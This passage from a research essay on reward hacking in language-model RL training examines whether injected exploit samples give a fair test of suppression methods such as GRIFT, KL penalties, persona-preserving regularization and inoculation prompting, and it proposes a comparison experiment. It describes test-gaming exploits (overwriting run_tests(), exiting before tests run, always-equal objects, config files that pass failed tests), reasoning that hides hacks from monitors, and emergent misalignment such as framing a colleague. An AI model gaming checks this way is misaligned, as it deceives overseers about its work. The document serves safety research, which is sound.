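Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\phi$ the weights of small adapters in five layers. GRIFT compresses this gradient into a shorter vector of length 1, the fingerprint, and divides all the fingerprints into two clusters. Someone then reads the 16 answers closest to the center of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacks. (In the experiments, a language model did the reading.)

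The responses came from models in training. In the math and code tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID, and a response counted as a hack if replacing the ID with a wrong one made the response wrong too. In the logic questions, hacking meant guessing the right choice without valid reasoning. GRIFT's F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was around 80% on logic and code. TRACE, which computes its score by cutting a model's reasoning short, reached about 60%, and a language model reading the reasoning reached about 40% on logic and 10% on code.

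To suppress hacking, Wang and colleagues stopped training before hacks took over, sampled new answers from the model, used GRIFT to discard suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest:

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | True accuracy, math | True accuracy, code |
|---|---|---|
| Without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| With the loophole, no countermeasure | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Checkpoint before hacks took over | 30.5% | 19.6% |
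| Then fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Then fine-tuned on answers selected by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Then fine-tuned on answers selected by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |

In math, most of the improvement over training with no countermeasure comes from stopping early. The random selection is the better comparison, and GRIFT beats it by about five points in math and seven in code.

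GRIFT is probably more sensitive than any other method here to whether the model wrote an answer itself. Its fingerprint is the gradient for training the model to imitate the answer. Unlikely tokens have the most weight in this gradient, and an injected exploit contains more of them than the model's own answers do. Scaling the fingerprint to length 1 removes the difference in size, but its direction still depends on which tokens had low probability under the model.

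Wang and colleagues found that hacks and honest answers didn't differ clearly in length or gradient size, so GRIFT must have used some other difference to separate them in the model's own text. With injected exploits, the clearest split into two clusters could easily be between stored and new text. Someone reading 16 stored examples would find only hacks and label the cluster correctly, but couldn't tell from the result that the clusters had separated the text by source.

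### Penalties on unlikely outputs

*Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a KL penalty as the usual way to limit reward hacking and proposes an alternative that steers training toward regions where the reward is more accurate. A KL penalty needs no information about hacks because it discourages any drift from the original model.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, compared it with a more selective penalty, persona-preserving regularization (PPR). Their starting point is that a model has a default persona, the way it behaves without a system prompt, which influences its behavior under other prompts too. PPR trains the model under one system prompt while penalizing changes in how it answers without one. They trained Qwen3-4B on the LeetCode problems with the `run_tests()` loophole, and measured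 these rates under the training prompt or, for inoculation prompting, with its training instruction replaced by that prompt:

| Training | Hacks | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| GRPO | 49.8% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty ($\beta=0.05$) | 0.0% | 40.7% |
| GRPO with PPR | 0.2% | 44.2% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 42.7% | 39.1% |

Both penalties stopped natural hacking. PPR kept more of the gain in problem solving, although the 3.5-point gap is similar to the variation between runs. PPR had the higher average under all four prompts tested.

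The KL penalty result contrasts sharply with the contamination experiments by Blagoev and colleagues, where penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 gave little protection against injected samples. Those experiments used other models, tasks and behaviors, but timing could plausibly explain much of the difference. Without injection, a model rarely samples hacks at first, so most groups don't push it toward hacking, while the penalty restrains it at every step. The hack may then fail to spread before the run ends, even if it would take over in a longer run. Injection puts a highly rewarded exploit into the groups from the start. A KL penalty that prevents hacking in practice could therefore fail a test with injected hacks.

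The penalty also becomes less informative when GRPO applies it to injected text. Using the estimate of KL from *DeepSeekMath*, and starting from a ratio of 1, the push on a token is

$$\left[\hat{A}-\beta\left(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\right)\right]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. As the model learns an unfamiliar token, the term in parentheses approaches 1, whether the token is part of the exploit or of a comment beside it. The penalty therefore responds to foreign text in general. At $\beta=0.05$, though, it can't exceed 0.05, while a lone exploit in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87. It is far too weak to cancel the exploit's first updates.

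PPR instead samples new answers from the model without a system prompt and applies its penalty to those, so injected text never enters the calculation directly. The penalty has an effect only once the model starts to write such text itself, and it would then apply to a copied layout or style as well as to the hack.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests how injection would affect PPR. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on demonstrations of reward hacking under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", with and without a penalty of this kind. Under other prompts, the penalty reduced hacking from 69.5% to 10.7%. Under the training prompt, hacking stayed high, at 74.2% with the penalty and 69.0% without it. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, PPR had removed hacking even under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that PPR makes the model less likely to sample a hack that reward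 could then reinforce, whereas demonstrations teach the hack directly.

An injected exploit is a demonstration repeated at every step, so PPR would probably look much weaker in a test with injected hacks than in one with natural hacks. The two experiments used different data and slightly different penalties, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of demonstrations.

### Changing the prompt

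Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to hack, or a description of the loophole, to the prompt during training and removes it afterward. This is meant to make the model associate hacking with the instruction and behave honestly without it. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has reported using the method on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, so a misleading test of the method would have practical consequences.

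Results on natural hacks in the LeetCode setting have been inconsistent. In *Steering RL Training*, some models hacked little once the instruction was removed, while others had learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and explained the loophole, but it also reduced coding performance the most. Zhao and colleagues measured hacking rates from 23.3% to 45.1% under four ordinary prompts, compared with 41.8% to 54.7% after standard GRPO.

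The method worked far better in Countdown-Code. Khalifa and colleagues added the sentence "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly" during training. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then cheated almost every time with the sentence and almost never without it. In the main experiments, these two models had learned to cheat only after being seeded with demonstrations. But the task and the wording also differed from the LeetCode tests, so seeding may not explain the better result.

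There is reason to expect injection to favor inoculation prompting, though. In a natural run, inoculation prompting ties the hack to the instruction, but it also makes the model hack more often during training and so gives it more practice. With injection, the experimenter decides how many exploits the model trains on, which largely removes the extra practice from the comparison.

Injection can also mean that the model trains on text written under a different prompt. In ordinary reinforcement learning with inoculation, the model writes its answer under the same instruction it trains on. A stored exploit may have been written without that instruction. If the training code adds the instruction later, the exploit becomes a fine-tuning example under a new prompt. *Steering RL Training* notes that earlier successes in preventing reward hacking with inoculation came from fine-tuning. A control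 with an irrelevant instruction would be useful whether or not the text was written under the inoculation instruction, because *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites work that attributes part of inoculation's effect to the use of any fixed training prompt.

Recontextualization deliberately changes the prompt between generation and training. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages hacking, and the training code then replaces that prompt with a more permissive one. The first prompt reduces the number of hacks, and the replacement ensures that training never rewards a hack under a prompt that discouraged it. Changing the prompt also makes all the training data somewhat off-policy. The method's developers found that this mismatch interacts with GRPO's clipping and restrains the updates, so even random instructions can help.

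The model doesn't write the injected exploits, so they bypass the discouraging prompt. A test with injected hacks would therefore cover only the change to the permissive prompt, and would probably underestimate how well the method works. The injected text would also be off-policy for two reasons, the change of prompt and the foreign source, so it would be hard to tell what had restrained the updates.

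### What injection can test well

Natural tests also have weaknesses. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*, each run took 8 to 12 hours on an H200, so ten runs of a single method took 80 to 120 hours. On an easier set of problems, only 60% of runs without any countermeasure learned to hack, so three runs of a useless method would have about a 6% chance of showing no hacking. Injection guarantees that every run encounters the exploit, and it lets the experimenter compare two methods with the same exploits on the same problems at the same steps.

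Injected hacks are well suited to testing a method that uses only an exact label. A rule that runs the true tests and checks for an overwritten `run_tests()` gives the same label whoever wrote the code. An experimenter can use injected hacks to quickly confirm that a penalty lowers the right advantages or that gradient routing sends the right updates to the quarantine adapter. It is harder to determine how completely removing the adapter then removes the hack, because a hack with an unusual style may be easier to isolate than one in the model's own style.

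Injection can also show whether learned hacking persists. The experimenter injects exploits until the model hacks by itself, then stops injecting and continues training. The model generates every later hack itself, so a suppression method introduced at that point must handle on-policy text. wassname's model without routing still hacked on about a third of problems 30 steps after the last injection, so some hacking can remain to be suppressed. The model may still copy the style of the stored exploits, and the test would show whether a method can stop an established hack, not whether it can prevent the model from discovering one.

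Failure on injected hacks is also informative for some methods. A judge or probe that misses them despite the extra clues is unlikely to catch subtler hacks that the model develops under pressure. But a KL penalty or PPR that fails to stop injected hacks may still prevent natural ones.

The biases in this table are inferences, and their size is unknown:

| Method | Signal used | Likely bias with injected hacks | Acceptable use of injection |
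|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Exact label | Looks perfect, because it removes the injections | Checking the code |
| Penalty | Exact label | May prevent discovery unfairly, or harm accuracy | Checking the effect on advantages |
| Screening or penalty | Probe or judge | Looks better, because stored exploits can't adapt | Ruling out monitors that fail even here |
| Advantage Modification | Activations along a shortcut direction | Either way, depending on how the source shifts the score | Hacking that persists after injection stops |
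| GRIFT | Gradients for imitating each answer | Looks better, because the clusters may separate sources | Hacking that persists after injection stops |
| KL penalty | Drift from the original model on training text | Looks worse, because the hack needs no discovery | Measuring resistance to repeated demonstrations |
| PPR | Drift in the model's answers without a system prompt | Looks worse, for the same reason | Measuring resistance to repeated demonstrations |
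| Inoculation prompting | Instruction present only in training | Looks better, because the instruction can't increase the number of injected hacks | Testing whether the hack stays tied to the instruction |
| Recontextualization | Contrast between two prompts | Looks worse, because exploits bypass the discouraging prompt | Testing the permissive prompt alone |

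## How can hacks be produced for a fairer test?

Letting a model discover the hack itself avoids the biases of injected text, and the cost can be modest for a small model. Each run in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours on four H200 chips, or 12 GPU-hours. In *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, Wong puts that whole project's computing costs at $7,909, of which $7,025 was for chip rental and $884 for the language-model judge.

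Shortcuts are more useful to someone with a single graphics card, or where natural hacking doesn't appear. EleutherAI, whose Qwen3 models hardly hacked unless asked to, made it a top priority to get GPT-OSS-20B hacking reliably in a semi-realistic environment. Seeding by fine-tuning on a few hacks is one option. These are the others:

| Route | Main extra cost | What the experimenter controls | Who writes the hacks during training |
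|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hacking | A full-length run every time | The loophole | The model |
| Balanced injection | A stock of hacks and honest solutions | The hack, its dose and its timing | Another source, until injection stops |
| Warm start | One natural run, shared by all later runs | The starting rate of hacking | The model |
| Synthetic documents | Training on roughly 150 to 200 million tokens of documents | Which hacks the model reads about | The model |
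| Hints in the prompt | Almost none | Which hacks the prompt describes, and in what tone | The model, after reading a description |
| Reasoning prefixes | Fine-tuning a copy of the model | How the reasoning begins | A copy starts the reasoning and the model finishes |

### Injecting honest solutions as well

The simplest way to make injection a fairer test is to add as many correct solutions as hacks, all from the same source. A batch of 32 might then contain four hacks, four correct solutions and 24 of the model's own answers. The public LeetCode demonstrations include both kinds, so this takes almost no extra work, but no one appears to have published results from it.

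Balancing weakens the link between an answer's source and whether it is a hack, but does not remove it. Half of the injected answers are hacks, compared with about one in a thousand of the model's own early answers. A classifier that recognized only the source would flag all eight injected answers, for a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its $F_{0.5}$ score would be 0.56, higher than the 0.45 that the best label-free vector reached on the model's own answers in the gradient-routing experiment.

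Balancing might not make a placebo fail. If a vector about vampires sends all the injected text to the quarantine adapter, the hacks still go there, and removing the adapter still removes them. The honest solutions go there too, so the model would solve problems less well, but the hacks would not survive. Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by also scoring the method on the injected answers alone, where the source can't distinguish hacks from honest solutions.

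A balanced batch of injected answers still lacks failed attempts. Most of a model's own answers to hard problems fail, while every injected answer succeeds, so the update favors the source's style in general. Adding the source's failures would fix that, but the update would then reduce the probability of text the model was already unlikely to write, which probably lowered accuracy in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Taking all the stored text from an earlier natural run of the same model should reduce the problem, because it would supply hacks, correct solutions and failed attempts at both in a similar style.

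### Starting from a checkpoint that already hacks

In a warm start, the experimenter trains the model normally, saves a checkpoint once hacking has begun, and tests every suppression method from that checkpoint. The model writes all the hacks itself. On the LeetCode problems, skipping the first 80 of 200 steps would shorten each later run by 40%.

A measured hack rate, such as 5% of answers, is a better signal than the first hack for when to save the checkpoint. At Qwen3-4B's starting rate of 0.09%, an attempted hack appears about every four steps in batches of 256 and every 35 steps in batches of 32, even if the model has learned nothing. The experimenter should also continue one run from the checkpoint without any countermeasure, because early hacking isn't always stable. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a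 replication study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a model that learned to hack, fell to almost zero reward, and then learned to hack again.

The remaining confound is that the model first learns the hack before the method under test is applied. In gradient routing, the hack is already in the model's main weights when the two new adapters start training, so removing the quarantine adapter can't remove it. The test therefore covers how hacking grows but not how the model discovers it. The effect of a KL penalty also depends on the reference model, since the penalty resists the hack if the reference is the original model but helps preserve it if the reference is the saved checkpoint.

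Runs from one checkpoint also share a history, so they aren't fully independent. Lyu and colleagues started 33 of their runs from three fine-tuned models, so they also counted results by starting model. Those runs and the six with only two seeded patterns covered nine starting models. Exposure identified the first exploited pattern for all nine, propensity alone for four, and the judge's false-positive rate alone for two.

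### Documents that describe exploits

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on invented articles, research papers and blog posts. If these documents describe exploits, the model learns that the exploits exist, but it must still try them during reinforcement learning to get any reward from them.

Golechha and colleagues generated about 70,000 documents on three ways to cheat a Python test. The code can end the program before the tests run, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that marks failed tests as passed. They trained models on these documents, applied ordinary instruction tuning, and then used a variant of GRPO to train the models on programming-contest problems. The prompt didn't mention the exploits.

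When asked general questions about reward hacking, the document-trained models named the three exploits in 25% to 30% of answers, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. They still hardly ever hacked before reinforcement learning. Afterward, both models from the open Olmo 3 family hacked reliably, but neither GPT-OSS model learned to.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used about 49,000 documents on the same three exploits, and hacking emerged in all four of its models. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly hacked by ending the program early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly used the configuration file.

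A model may also ignore what the documents describe. In a small informal experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B didn't hack in two runs without documents and hacked more in runs after document training. But it mostly stored the expected test outputs in a lookup table, an exploit the documents hadn't taught. Results were similar when every document opened and closed with a warning that its contents were false, though two runs per condition were too few to detect small differences between documents with and without the warning.

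### Hints in the prompt

The easiest way to produce hacks is to describe the exploits in the system prompt during training. Golechha and colleagues did this but asked the models not to use the exploits. All four models learned to hack under most KL penalty strengths, including the GPT-OSS models that had not learned to hack from documents alone. Hu and colleagues tried five prompts, ranging from a request to hack to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. Hacking emerged with every prompt, and the prohibitions only delayed and modestly reduced it.

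A hint supplies the idea of the hack, as injection does, so it bypasses methods that work by preventing discovery. The model's hacks may also repeat wording from the hint, which would make them easier for a text or activation monitor to detect. The learned behavior may depend on the hint, so experimenters need to measure hacking both with and without it.

### Prefixes that lead the model toward an exploit

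EleutherAI developed reasoning interpolation to study hacks that are still too rare to sample. The team fine-tunes a copy of the model on exploits without reasoning. The copy then solves problems with its reasoning turned on, and about 34% of its answers contain working exploits. The original model then continues from the opening words of the copy's reasoning.

The purpose was to estimate how often the model would hack without help. For $n$ attempts, the estimate is

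$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, and $p(y_i)$ and $q(y_i)$ are the probabilities of the opening $y_i$ under the original model and the copy. EleutherAI compared these estimates with direct sampling as the model learned to exploit:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Rate from direct sampling |
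|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The early estimates are too low by a factor of up to 100,000, and some of the late ones exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability. A safety check that relied on the absolute numbers would therefore badly underestimate a rare hack. The trend over the first three checkpoints was more useful, because it perfectly separated the exploits that later passed 10% from those that didn't. But there were only 16 cases, and the task was mostly to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that weren't.

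The same openings could produce hacks for a training run. At the first checkpoint, 100 words of the copy's reasoning raised the exploit rate to more than 600 times the unaided rate. If the training code left those words out of the update, the model would learn only from text it had written itself. EleutherAI used the openings for measurement, not for reinforcement learning, so this is untested.

Such hacks would still differ from natural ones. The model would be continuing an opening it might rarely write on its own, and the hack would be deliberate from the start, unlike most early exploits in EleutherAI's experiment. The technique also needs a model that reasons before answering, which Qwen3-4B did not do in the LeetCode runs.

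### How the route affects later behavior

The cheapest route would be good enough if all of them led to the same kind of model. Hu and colleagues found large differences in one behavior that matters for monitoring, namely whether the model's written reasoning admits to the hack. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the reasoning, and it agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 150 cases. The table gives the share of hacks that the reasoning acknowledged:

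| Model | Prompt asks for hacks | Neutral prompt | Prompt forbids hacks | Documents, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.7% | 97.7% | 0.0% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.0% | 20.3% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.3% | 100.0% | 88.6% | 0.0% |

A monitor that reads the reasoning would look excellent on Gemma's hacks under a neutral prompt but useless on its hacks after document training. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the monitor would look better on the hacks after document training. The documents may not be the only cause of these differences, because the prompted runs began from released instruction-tuned models, while the document-trained models were instruction-tuned separately.

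How a model learned to hack can affect how much its hacking rate changes with the sampling method. In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues found that their seeded 7B model cheated on 96.3% of problems when it always chose the most likely token, but on 85.0% when it sampled normally. Their 3B model, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, cheated on about 60% either way.

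The route can also affect behavior outside the training task. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns a narrow bad behavior, such as reward hacking, starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. Anthropic reported this after reward hacking in its own training environments, and Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce it with open models. Averaged over six tests, Olmo-7B's misbehavior rate was 4.0% and 4.3% in two runs with hints, and 12.8% and 10.0% in two runs with documents. Most of the difference came from one test in which the model can frame a colleague for a compliance violation. It did so in 18% of cases after training with hints, and in 65% and 39% after training with documents. Olmo-32B showed no such gap, with an average rate of 6.4% in its most misaligned run with hints and about 6% with documents.

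Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, made a cleaner comparison, using Llama-3.3-70B with hints in the prompt throughout. In some runs, they first trained the model on 56,000 documents that portrayed reward hacking as acceptable and useful to developers. They intended this to prevent emergent misalignment, and the model did come to describe hacking more favorably. But it also learned to hack sooner and became more misaligned, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

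Part of that gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had raised the score on one test. Excluding that test, learning to hack raised the document-trained model's score by 0.134 and the original model's by 0.033. Both kinds of model were hacking almost 100% of the time by the end, so the same training had about four times as much effect on the document-trained model. In a separate experiment, documents linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their outcomes. Learning to hack then made the model more consequentialist, an effect that neither the documents nor the hacking had alone.

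A model that hacks without documents or hints may show no wider misalignment. When one group of researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of hackable coding tasks, both came to hack often, but their scores on the same kinds of misalignment test stayed near zero. The models and tasks differ too much from those in the other studies to attribute this result only to the lack of documents and hints. Still, when researchers test whether suppressing a hack also prevents wider misalignment, the result could depend on how they produced the hack.

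### A direct comparison of injected and natural hacks

Finding out whether results with injected hacks predict results with natural ones requires testing the same method on both. Qwen3-4B on the LeetCode problems is a good setting because the model hacked in every run without countermeasures. The medical chat and biography environments from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* would allow the test to be repeated on tasks other than coding.

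The experiment would have four arms:

| Arm | Added during the first 30 steps | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Nothing | The standard against which to judge the others |
| Hacks only | Stored hacks | Reproduces the usual shortcut |
| Balanced | The same hacks and as many correct solutions from the same source | Weakens the clue about the source |
| No-injection control | Nothing, and the grader has no loophole | Measures honest learning and what a method costs when there is nothing to suppress |

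Every run would last 200 steps, with 256 rollouts per step in groups of 16. The model would write every rollout itself for the 170 steps after injection stops. The natural arm would also show how much hacking appears by any given step without injection.

Four doses would cover the useful range: one hack every four steps (0.1% of rollouts), one per step (0.4%), 16 per step (6.25%, one in each group) and 32 per step (12.5%, two in each group). The highest dose matches the share of hacks in the gradient-routing test. The lowest is close to Qwen3-4B's own starting rate, so any remaining difference from natural hacking would come from the text of the hacks, not their frequency. But this realistic dose supplies only seven or eight hacks in 30 steps and may not speed up hacking at all.

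Gradient routing is a suitable method to start with, since its earlier result is the one in doubt. The experiment would compare five ways of sorting rollouts between the two adapters:

- **Hack vector:** the direction from honest solutions to hacks.
- **Placebo:** a direction for an unrelated contrast, such as vampires and werewolves.
- **Random direction:** drawn from within the small space to which the adapter responds, for a fair comparison.
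- **Provenance classifier:** trained to tell the stored source's honest solutions from the model's own, on separate problems. It never sees a hack, so it can only learn about the source.
- **No sorting:** both adapters learn from every rollout, and the experimenter still removes one at the end, because removing an adapter can reduce hacking by itself.

One placebo is not enough, but a full training run for each would take a lot of compute. The experimenter can save the rollouts and score many unrelated directions on them as placebo classifiers. If the hack vector were no better than the placebos, it would outscore all 19 of a set of 19 only one time in 20.

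Three runs per condition would also be too few. Jose and Stastny note that with four runs in one condition and five in the other, the smallest p-value their test can give is 0.008. With three in each, the same kind of two-sided test can't go below 0.1, even if the results don't overlap. Five in each lowers the minimum to 0.008. Each run also needs far more test answers than the 32 used in the gradient-routing experiment. *Steering RL Training* took ten samples per problem.

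The whole design needs about 155 runs. This assumes that the natural arm and the lowest and highest doses use all five sorting rules, the other doses use no sorting, and the control has two versions, one without sorting and one with the hack vector. At 12 GPU-hours per run and an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the runs would cost about $5,600, less than the project that introduced the LeetCode setting.

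After step 30, the experimenter would mainly measure how often the model hacks once the quarantine adapter is removed, and how many problems it solves. They would also run the provenance classifier on the hacks the model now writes itself. If the classifier still flags these hacks, the model has copied the source's style, and routing may still be detecting that style. If the classifier doesn't flag them and hacking stays low, absorption is the better explanation.

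Different results would support or undermine injection as a proxy:

| Result | Verdict on injection |
|---|---|
| The hack vector beats the placebo and the provenance classifier by similar margins in the natural and injected arms | Supports it for this method |
| The placebo or provenance classifier matches the hack vector in the hacks-only arm, but fails in the natural arm | Counts against it, because the source was enough to sort the rollouts |
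| The hack vector works on injected hacks and fails on natural ones | Counts against it, even if the placebos fail everywhere |
| The hack vector fails on injected hacks and works on natural ones | Counts against it, because the shortcut would reject a useful method |
| The balanced arm agrees with the natural arm, but the hacks-only arm doesn't | Supports balanced injection only |
| Only the lowest dose agrees with the natural arm | Supports injection only where it may save little time |

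Showing that injection is generally reliable requires testing several methods, though one is enough to show that it can mislead. The experimenter would add methods with different expected biases, such as a KL penalty, a penalty from a judge and inoculation prompting, and check whether the methods rank in the same order in the injected and natural arms. With four methods, the two rankings would match by chance about 4% of the time.

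The strongest version of the test would use the injected arms to predict the ranking and record the prediction before the natural runs begin. Lyu and colleagues worked this way in their later experiments. They correctly predicted which exploit would take over next in three of the four runs where they had blocked one with a rule. Using the judge's false-positive rate alone would not have identified the next exploit in any of the four.
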